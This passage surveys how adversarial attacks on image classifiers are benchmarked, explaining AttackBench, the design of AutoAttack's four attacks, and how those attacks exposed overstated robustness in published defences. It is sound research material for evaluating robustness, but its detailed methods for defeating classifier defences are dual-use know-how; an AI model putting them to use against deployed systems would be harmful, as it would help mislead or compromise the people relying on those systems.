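A shared library makes a test repeatable, but the attack in it may still be weak. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib) and from the original authors' code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, most of which had some defence. They report 815 runs in total, but the two groups they list, 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, add up to 650.

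Every implementation ran with its default settings, apart from a few necessary adjustments, and was limited to 2,000 queries per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations. This allows about 1,000 steps of an ordinary gradient attack. Once an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can't make further progress. AttackBench also records the best adversarial example the attack found, because some implementations return only the last image they tried.

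Some attacks look for the smallest change, while others, like PGD, work within a fixed ε. To compare them, AttackBench runs the fixed-ε attacks up to ten times per image. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper bound, then narrows the interval by binary search. All these runs share the limit of 2,000 queries.

For each network, Cinà and colleagues then take the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image. These distances form the best known curve of robust accuracy against ε. An implementation's optimality on that network is

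$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}$$

where ρ is the ordinary accuracy, ε₀ the value at which the best known curve reaches zero, A the area under the implementation's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best known curve. An implementation that matches the best known distance on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. The ranking uses the average over all networks.

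Suppose a network classifies four images correctly and the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then ρε₀ is 4, and A* is the average distance, 2.5. An attack that finds 1, 3, 3 and 4 has an area of 2.75, so its optimality is 1.25/1.5, or 83%. If the hardest image needed a distance of 40 instead of 4, the attack would score 99% despite the same error on the second image. One very robust image can therefore push all scores on a network towards 100%, so the ranking of the attacks is more informative than the gaps between their scores.

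Under the l-infinity distance, the best attack was the targeted version of APGD, a PGD variant by Croce and Hein that is part of AutoAttack. It scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. DDN was best for l2, and σ-zero for l0. Members of the AttackBench team had invented DDN and σ-zero and written AdvLib, one of the best-performing libraries. However, the ranking is based on measured distances and the team has published its code, so others can check it.

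### The same attack in different libraries

PGD is one of the simplest attacks in the comparison, and the libraries still disagree about it. These are the optimality scores on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, for implementations that eventually fooled it on practically every image:

| Library | PGD, l-infinity | PGD, l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| ART | 96.8% | 93.3% |
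| AdvLib | 95.9% | 29.4% |
| Foolbox | 94.6% | 86.4% |

The l2 version in DeepRobust is missing from the table because it succeeded on only 9.5% of images, even with no limit on the size of the change. The network misclassified about 7.6% without any attack, so a tester who relied on this code would have concluded that the network was almost perfectly robust.

Differences in default settings explain some of the largest gaps. For the l1 distance on CIFAR-10, APGD's original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points for each ε and the original from one, so ART's version ran out of queries before it could try smaller values of ε. With unlimited queries, the extra starting points would help. On ImageNet with the l-infinity distance, AdvLib's version did better than the original, scoring 97% against 39.1%, and the two used different loss functions.

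Foolbox's version of DDN matched AdvLib at the top of the l2 ranking, but its version of the Brendel–Bethge attack, which was developed in Tübingen, succeeded on only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images under l2. On the network in the table, the Brendel–Bethge attack made an average of 646 predictions per image but only 2 gradient computations, so it probably seldom got beyond the search for a starting image. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack works once it has one.

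The lower part of the ranking, which includes the failed attacks, is less reliable than the top. On the same network, Torchattacks' version of APGD made one prediction per image, computed no gradients and found no adversarial examples beyond the images that were already misclassified. Its optimality should be zero by the formula, but Cinà and colleagues list it at 70.9%.

Using one library for two networks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. AdvLib's l2 version of PGD scored 78.5% on an undefended network and 29.4% on the adversarially trained one, so it would probably exaggerate the benefit of the defence. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues advise testers to examine an implementation, including its loss function and number of restarts, before relying on it. Running a second library's version of the same attack is an easy way to find implementation faults. But even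 the best implementations missed some of the smallest known changes, and none reached 100% in the overall ranking. Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining several attacks can give a better estimate of robustness.

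## How AutoAttack works: four attacks with no settings to tune

Running several attacks gives a reliable estimate only if each one works without being tuned to the network, and PGD often doesn't. Croce and Hein traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and cross-entropy loss that it usually uses.

Both problems showed up in tests of one CIFAR-10 network, which its inventors had trained with a new loss function and without adversarial training. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran PGD on it with ε = 8/255, and its accuracy stayed at 90.2%. They then divided its logits by a million, which changes none of its decisions, and the same attack cut the accuracy to 12.9%. Making the steps five times as large cut it to 2.5%.

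AutoAttack replaces PGD with two self-adjusting versions of it and adds two attacks that search in different ways. The user supplies the network, the images, the distance measure and ε. Croce and Hein fixed all other settings in advance, using the same values for every dataset and network.

### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

Suppose the loss for one pixel value peaks at a change of +1, and PGD moves the value by 2 at every step. The change alternates between 0 and 2 and never reaches 1. Steps of 0.1 would find the peak, but would need 160 iterations to cross an allowed range from −8 to +8 and could get stuck at a minor peak. With most fixed step sizes, Croce and Hein saw the loss level off after a few iterations, so a large number of iterations is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

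Auto-PGD, or APGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. Each update takes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z and then mixes in some of the previous movement, which is known as momentum. Under the l-infinity distance, it is

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

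where η is the current step size. If a pixel value has just risen from 3 to 5 and the gradient now points down with a step size of 2, plain PGD would return to 3. APGD moves the value by 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −1, to 4, so momentum dampens the back-and-forth movement.

The first step size is 2ε, which can carry a value from one end of the allowed range to the other. APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints, which lie at fixed fractions $p_j$ of the total number of iterations:

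$$p_j = d_1 + \dots + d_j,\quad d_1 = 0.22,\quad d_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\ d_j - 0.03)$$

Here $d_j$ is the length of the interval before checkpoint j. Each interval is thus 0.03 shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 0.06. With 100 iterations, the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations long, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

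- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 of 22 steps.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches cycles that the first misses. If the loss repeatedly rises for four steps and then falls back to where it started, it rises in 80% of the steps but has no net increase.

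After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the step size starts at 16. If APGD halves it at every checkpoint, it falls to 1 after iteration 70 and 1/8 after iteration 93. APGD therefore explores the whole allowed set in the early iterations and refines the best point in the late ones. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint moves to 220, so APGD explores for longer. Croce and Hein observed that the loss then rises more slowly but ends higher.

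Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. On 32 of 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness, APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced robust accuracy further than the best of the six did. This is a demanding comparison because the best PGD version could differ from network to network. APGD lost mainly on networks where the largest step size, 2ε, worked best for PGD. On one of them, PGD with that step size reduced robust accuracy to 57.3%, while APGD reduced it to 62.0%. They suspect that such defences distort the loss so much that huge, nearly random jumps work better than following the gradient.

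The average gain was small, however. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that most often came out best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that APGD often performs about the same as PGD with a fixed step size, or worse. They found that PGD does run in cycles, usually at the edge of the allowed set, but mostly on images where the attack would have failed anyway. Once fixed-step PGD without momentum returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path forever, so a tester can stop there and get exactly the same result with up to 96% fewer iterations. They also report that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD usually comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that a full ensemble measures.

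An automatic step size therefore helps mostly when the tester would otherwise choose a bad one. The choice of loss can make a much larger difference.

### The DLR loss: ignoring the scale of the logits

In the cat, dog and ship example, the cross-entropy gradient vanished because the logits were so far apart that the computer rounded the probabilities of the wrong classes to zero. Networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which can't represent positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a gap of about 104 between the two highest logits is enough to cause this.

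A defence by Atzmon and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 model that seemed to have a robust accuracy of almost 80%, has this problem even with its original logits. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on it with 1,000 test images, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. In the comparison of APGD with six versions of PGD, all seven attacks gave the same robust accuracy for this model, 78.94%, because the step size makes no difference when the gradient is zero.

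A tester could divide each network's logits by a constant, but the right constant varies between networks and would be another setting to tune. A common alternative is the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. For logits of 10, 8 and 3, where the first class is correct, the loss is −2. It becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image. This loss avoids the exponential function, and PGD using it measured between 40% and 42% on the model of Atzmon and colleagues. But its value still depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits in the example by 100 changes the loss to −200, and an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradient too.

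Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing one difference of logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_w - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, $z_w$ the highest logit among the wrong classes, $z_{(1)}$ the largest logit of all and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the other two have 8 and 3, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 3) = −2/7. Multiplying all logits by 100 gives −200/700, the same number. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the loss either, because the differences stay the same. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classification is correct and positive when it is wrong. The attack can raise the loss by narrowing the gap between the two largest logits or by widening the gap between the largest and the third largest, which favours points where only two classes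 compete. The loss needs at least three classes because it uses the third-largest logit.

The targeted form pushes the image towards one chosen class t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With a fourth logit of 1 and the third class as the target, the original denominator would give (3 − 10)/(10 − 3) = −1, and the loss would stay at −1 for any image with the same ranking. The new denominator gives −7/8, which the attack can improve by changing the image. The target only guides the search, since the attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

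Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss in APGD lowered the average robust accuracy on the 43 networks from 54.00% to 48.53%. Most of this drop comes from a few networks on which cross-entropy fails badly. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy was slightly stronger, with a robust accuracy of 44.6% compared with 46.0% for DLR. The Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

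On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with five untargeted runs. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 networks, by as much as 12 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation, since it used almost twice as many runs. The untargeted version did better on most of the MNIST networks.

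### FAB: stepping to the boundary and back

APGD looks for any adversarial example within ε. FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, instead looks for the nearest one, so a single run gives the robust accuracy at every ε. It works in five steps:

1. It approximates the network around the current point by a linear function. The boundary between the correct class c and another class l is then flat, and its l2 distance is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of the gradient of that difference. FAB picks the class whose boundary is nearest.
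2. It projects two points onto this flat boundary, the current point and the original image, while keeping all pixel values valid.
3. It moves to a weighted average of the two projections, with a small overshoot to make sure it crosses the real boundary. The original's projection gets a weight of at most 10% in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, because the approximation is less accurate that far away.
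4. If the new point has a wrong label, FAB saves it if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and starts again from there.
5. After the last iteration, it searches for a closer point on the line between the best adversarial example and the original, using three more predictions.

In the two-pixel example, the original lies at (0, 0) and the label changes once the first pixel has risen by 3. Suppose FAB has reached (2.5, 2). Projecting this point and the original onto the boundary gives (3, 2) and (3, 0). Leaving out the overshoot, their weighted average is (3, 1.8), which has the wrong label. FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original, to (2.7, 1.62), and continues to (3, 1.47). The distance from the original has fallen from 3.50 to 3.34, and further rounds bring it closer to the minimum of 3.

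The older DeepFool attack uses the same linear approximation but stops at the first misclassified point and doesn't steer its steps towards the original point. FAB also has no step size. Its steps depend on ratios in which the scale of the logits cancels out, and Croce and Hein proved that rescaling the logits doesn't change its output. On the network that still had 90.2% accuracy under ordinary PGD, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any adjustment.

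FAB was only slightly stronger than PGD for l-infinity (45.5% compared with 46.1%), but the difference was much larger for l2 (35.6% and 44.9%) and l1 (29.5% and 49.5%). These figures are averages over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five values of ε for each distance. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better for both l-infinity and l2. Both attacks had the same number of restarts in each comparison.

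The original version of FAB computes the gradient of every logit in each iteration, which takes a lot of computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class, so the amount of computation per iteration no longer depends on the number of classes.

### Square Attack: random search without gradients

APGD and FAB both need gradients. Square Attack uses only the scores the network assigns to the classes, so masked gradients can't affect it. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues based it on random search. Random search, one of the simplest optimization methods, tries a random change and keeps it only if the result improves.

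The l-infinity version starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it randomly raises or lowers each of the three colours by the full ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position and sets each colour within it to ε above or below its original value. It keeps a change only if the change narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong class's score. The attack ends as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

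The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, the first ones cover 80% of the image, and the attack halves this share after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations. For a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the side of the square falls from 29 pixels to 20, 14, 10, 7, 5 and 4.

The shape matters because most image networks begin with convolutional filters, each of which responds to a small square window of the image. A change can affect a filter most when it fills the filter's whole window. Sixteen altered pixels in a 4 × 4 square completely fill four 3 × 3 windows, but in a 2 × 8 rectangle they fill none. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that squares, or shapes as close to them as the number of pixels allows, contain the most such windows.

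They also tested each design choice on an ordinary ResNet-50 for ImageNet with ε = 0.05. Every variant fooled the network on all the images, but with very different numbers of queries:

| Shape of each change | Sign of the change | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Random for every value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
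| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the gain comes from grouping the altered pixels, and squares work slightly better than rectangles. On VGG-16, another ImageNet network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

The l2 version has a limited budget for the total change. It picks two square windows at random, removes the existing change from one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the change in the other.

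Masked gradients make PGD unreliable for l2 attacks on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks. With an l2 limit of 2.5, the network's robust accuracy was 69.2% under one run of PGD, 36.0% under PGD with 100 random restarts, and 2.4% under one run of Square Attack with at most 10,000 queries.

### How the four attacks combine

The standard version of AutoAttack runs the attacks in a fixed order. Counting each prediction and each gradient computation as one query, the largest possible cost per image follows from the number of iterations:

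| Attack | Runs | Maximum queries |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run | 5,000 |

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks changes its label, so even a weak attack can improve the estimate if it succeeds where the others fail. Croce and Hein chose different kinds of attacks for this reason and because any one of them may fail completely. On a defence whose output jumps as the input changes, FAB broke no images, while Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79% to 20%.

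Once an attack has broken an image, the later attacks skip it. Robust networks take the most computation to test because most of their images go through all four stages. In *Less is More*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. The table compares an adversarially trained network with one whose defence relies on masked gradients. The success rates and average queries per image are cumulative.

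| Attacks run so far | Adversarially trained: success | Queries | Masked gradients: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 65.6% | 142 |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 1,440 | 76.7% | 610 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 76.7% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.3% | 1,766 |

On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack took up more than three quarters of the running time and found nothing new. Two other adversarially trained networks gave almost the same results. Melis and colleagues conclude that these two attacks aren't worth the running time on networks without masked gradients. But a tester usually doesn't know in advance whether a new defence masks its gradients, and on the one network that did, leaving out Square Attack would have overstated robust accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. The case for leaving out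 FAB is stronger, although it rests on a small sample of four networks.

Some researchers already shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, reduces APGD from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. The resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, so comparing them with results from the full test would slightly favour the networks given the shorter one.

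### Other versions, including one for random networks

The *AutoAttack* documentation (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes several versions, so a result labelled "AutoAttack" is ambiguous unless it names one. The standard version has used the targeted forms of APGD-DLR and FAB since August 2020. AutoAttack+ takes more computation. It adds untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB, and runs both of these and APGD on cross-entropy with five restarts each. A custom version runs any attacks the user selects. Since September 2021, the software has automatically checked for signs that the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient.

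A version for the l1 distance followed in March 2021. Under this distance, changing a few values a lot can be more effective than changing all of them slightly. According to *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), which uses APGD for adversarial training, the attack therefore changes only the values with the largest gradients at each step and then projects the image back into the allowed set.

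Networks with a random component need a different procedure because the same image may get a different label each time. In their 2020 experiments, Croce and Hein ran APGD with untargeted losses, computing the gradient 20 times at each point and using the average for the next step. Square Attack kept a change only if it lowered the average loss over 20 predictions, and it ran for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000. Croce and Hein left out FAB for most of these networks because it stops so close to the boundary that a small random variation can restore the correct label.

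Cross-entropy worked slightly better than DLR on these networks. Croce and Hein point out that maximising cross-entropy lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which helps when a single misclassification isn't enough. To measure final accuracy, they classified each altered image five times and, for each original, kept the version that the network misclassified most often.

The "rand" version in the software runs only the two APGD attacks, with 20 gradients per step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who modified the software to make *AutoAttackFix*, report that AutoAttack underperforms on random networks because it checks each altered image with a single prediction. A change that fools the network only one time in five therefore has a 20% chance of being counted as a success. If it is counted, the later attacks skip the image, even if one of them could have found a change that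 works nearly every time.

Because the settings are fixed, a tester also can't use extra computing time to improve the standard estimate, and the result doesn't show how far that estimate is from the best other attacks could achieve. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built ensembles from attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest change, and let the tester choose the total number of queries. They used one set of networks to select the attacks and divide the queries among them, then tested the ensembles on 13 other networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The comparison used their own measure, which averages over all values of ε.

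For l2, their ensemble used 4,000 queries per image and matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of the 13 networks. For l-infinity, it did so on at most 10 of 13. A measure that covers all values of ε favours attacks designed to minimise the change to the image, since APGD and Square Attack search within a single limit. Even so, the l2 result suggests that AutoAttack could use its queries more efficiently.

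## What AutoAttack found in published defences

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most from leading conferences, without adjusting its settings for individual defences. Where possible, they tested the original networks, which the defences' developers had published or sent them. Otherwise, they retrained a network with the developers' code.

Of these networks, 49 are deterministic, so they always give the same answer for the same image. On 48 of them, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The median drop was 3.9 percentage points, but 13 networks dropped by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. On the remaining network, by Qin and colleagues, AutoAttack measured 52.84%, compared with a reported 52.81%. They had run a version of PGD for 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, which takes far more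 computation than AutoAttack.

The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of six of the networks under each attack, all for the l-infinity distance. The last network classifies MNIST digits, with ε = 0.3. The others classify CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.02 for the diverse ensemble and at or just below 8/255 for the rest.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
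|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Softened training labels | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Fixed class centres | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Diverse ensemble | 30.4 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 88.55 | 0.00 |
| Largest activations only | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
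| Kernel mapping, MNIST | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other on the adversarially trained network. On the other five networks, the attacks' results differ by between 30 and almost 90 points, which helps explain why each defence had looked strong.

### Why the failed defences had looked strong

The network with softened labels comes from *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018). Wang and Zhang had noticed that the average squared length of the gradients was about 100 times smaller in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. They reasoned that if gradients become extremely small, gradient attacks are likely to fail however many steps they take. They therefore trained the network on images altered by a fast one-step attack and also changed the labels. For example, the label for a cat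 image gave some probability to the other classes instead of 100% to "cat", but "cat" kept at least nine times as much as any other class.

But small gradients can also be a form of gradient masking. The reported 66.9% came from 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and AutoAttack's own cross-entropy attack did no better. Croce and Hein then changed only the loss, keeping the search method, the number of steps and the restarts the same. Robust accuracy was 67.8% with cross-entropy, 63.8% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 36.6% with the DLR loss. Under ordinary PGD on the DLR loss, robust accuracy also fell from 49.0% with steps of ε/4, the size Wang and Zhang had used, to 35.2% with steps of 2ε.

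Wang and Zhang had also run a much longer test, with 1,000 steps on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which gave 59.3%. Measured from that figure, the drop under AutoAttack is still 32 points, instead of 40, so more steps alone would not have revealed the problem. Networks from three other papers showed a similar pattern, with reported accuracies between 57% and 69% and AutoAttack results between 34% and 37%.

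The network with fixed class centres had a different weakness. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) chose one fixed point for each class in the network's internal feature space. Training pulls each image's features towards the point for its class, and the network predicts the class whose point is nearest. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200. With gaps that wide, the cross-entropy attack had almost no gradient to follow and lowered accuracy only from 93.52% to 89.48%.

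Pang and colleagues expected that standard attacks might fail, so they attacked with their own training loss and reported 31.4% accuracy. They also checked that the result was stable on a smaller network. Accuracy stopped falling when they ran PGD for 100 or 200 steps instead of 50. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs came closer to the white-box results as it used more samples, lowering accuracy from 57% to 41% and then 37%. They took this as evidence against gradient masking. But when Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with the older Carlini–Wagner loss on the larger network, its accuracy fell to about 0.5%.

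The inventors' own results included a sign that the defence was weak. An l2 attack fooled the smaller network with an average change of 0.17, much closer to the 0.07 needed for an ordinary network than to the 0.63 or more needed for adversarially trained ones.

For both of these defences, a gradient attack and a black-box attack gave similar estimates of robust accuracy that were far too high. On the network with softened labels, Square Attack gave 66.77%, almost exactly the reported figure. Agreement between two attacks is therefore good evidence only if at least one of them works well on that network.

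The problem with the diverse ensemble was simpler. Its inventors had tested it with too few attack steps. The defence combines three networks trained to spread their probabilities for the wrong classes differently, in the hope that one altered image won't fool them all. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the inventors ran PGD and two similar attacks for only 10 steps of ε/10. An attack that starts from the original image can then reach the limit only if every step goes in the same direction. When Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps with five restarts, accuracy fell to 0.24%, even with the cross-entropy loss.

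The fifth network, by Xiao and colleagues, has masked gradients by design. Each layer passes on only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the logits jump, and the gradient is accurate only very close to the image. FAB therefore failed completely, and Square Attack did best of the four. Xiao and colleagues had tried black-box attacks, but only transfer attacks from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two networks with the same design can still differ greatly internally, which makes such attacks weak.

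The result again depended on the choice of loss for the MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues. PGD on cross-entropy left accuracy at about 20%, while PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced it to zero with every step size Croce and Hein tried.

### What each attack added

Croce and Hein also measured how badly each attack could fail by taking the largest gap between its result and that of the best single attack on the same network. The "lower than reported" column counts the deterministic networks on which the attack alone reduced accuracy below the figure in the original paper.

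| Attack | Largest gap to the best attack | Lower than reported |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted DLR | under 12 points | 45 of 49 |
| FAB | 59 points | 39 of 49 |
| Square Attack | 70 points | 17 of 49 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 89 points | 21 of 49 |

The figure of 70 points for Square Attack is too low because it excludes the diverse ensemble, which Croce and Hein list in an appendix. The gap for that defence was 88.5 points.

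Targeted APGD is the best choice for a tester who can run only one attack. But on the network by Xiao and colleagues, it alone would have left accuracy at 32%, while the full ensemble lowered it to 18.5%. Combining attacks also helps when several of them work. On the network with softened labels, the four attacks together lowered accuracy to 26.93%, about 2 points below the best single attack. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the difference was only a quarter of a point.

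Square Attack contributed most on MNIST, where it reduced accuracy more than any other attack on eight of the nine networks and tied for the lowest accuracy on the ninth. On the network by Jang and colleagues, accuracy was 88.00% under Square Attack and 93.56% under the best gradient attack. Such a gap is a warning sign of masked gradients, and it appeared even on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues (88.56% compared with 90.57%). Adversarial training on MNIST therefore probably masks gradients to some extent as well as making the network more robust.

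### Networks with random components

Croce and Hein tested six randomised networks, three of them at two values of ε, with the modified attacks described earlier. All nine results were lower than the reported figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. The adversarially trained version of ME-Net, a defence that randomly preprocesses each image, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

The largest drops were for JEM, a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues that also models which images are likely to occur. JEM can refine an image with random steps before classifying it, and the number in its name counts these steps. With ε = 8/255, the results were:

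| Network | Reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| JEM-1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| JEM-10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

According to the reported figures, ten random steps more than doubled robust accuracy, adding 28 points, but in the new test they added less than 4. Croce and Hein searched for adversarial examples only on JEM-0 and reused those images on the other two models, so an attack aimed directly at JEM-10 might lower its figure further. The reported figures are approximate because Croce and Hein extrapolated them from tables in the JEM paper, but an error in that step is very unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points.

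### How close the new figures are to the truth

AutoAttack's results are upper bounds too, and for some networks they are far too high. Croce and Hein showed this themselves on the network by Xiao and colleagues. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and 10 restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one restart, the network's accuracy under attack fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, measured on 500 images. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16% by averaging gradients over 20,000 random changes to each image.

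The bound is tight for the most robust MNIST network in the study, by Zhang and colleagues. Its certificate guarantees that at least 93.32% of test images have no adversarial example within the limit. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. None of the CIFAR-10 networks in the study has a certificate close to its measured accuracy, so how far AutoAttack overestimates their robustness is unknown.

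The 13 large drops among 49 networks are also not a failure rate for the whole field. Several researchers didn't reply to Croce and Hein or couldn't supply a network or code, and their defences may have been better or worse than those tested. Three of the 49 networks were retrained copies, including the MNIST network that fell from 64.25% to zero. That result shows the copy has no robustness, but the original could in principle have behaved differently. Some papers also reported accuracy on only part of the test set, but this is unlikely to explain more than a small difference.

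### What held up

The study changed the ranking of defences as well as their scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at ε = 8/255, the two with the highest reported accuracies, 68.7% and 66.9%, came 17th and 22nd under AutoAttack. Several networks whose inventors had claimed record robustness ranked below the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, which came tenth.

The most robust networks all used adversarial training or a variant of it. Carmon and colleagues' network had the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, 59.53%, followed by Alayrac and colleagues' with 56.03%. Both were trained with extra images. Hendrycks and colleagues' network, which was first trained on another dataset, came third with 54.92%. Not all networks trained in other ways lost most of their accuracy. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' network, trained with a penalty on the curvature of the loss, had 38.50%, compared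 with a reported 41.4%.

Adding adversarial training to a weak defence didn't always make it robust. The adversarially trained version of the diverse ensemble had a robust accuracy of 1.02%. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences made adversarial training less effective. If the attack used during training can't find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

AutoAttack often confirmed the accuracies reported in later papers. In the list that Croce and Hein maintained until September 2021, four CIFAR-10 networks by Gowal and colleagues are all within 0.1 percentage points of their reported accuracies, the best at 65.88%. Large errors still occurred, as with a network by Jin and Rinard whose accuracy fell from a reported 71.22% to 1.35%.

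*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as empirically robust, but notes that it lowers ordinary accuracy, scales poorly to larger models, and provides protection that doesn't carry over to other threat models.

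## When a fixed test is not enough: attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every network. Many researchers trust only the results of an adaptive attack, which is designed for the defence being tested. In their guidelines *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Brendel and Rauber, argue that researchers have tuned existing attacks to existing defences, so these attacks may fail against a new one. A real attacker would study the new defence first. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without an adaptive attack "of very limited utility".

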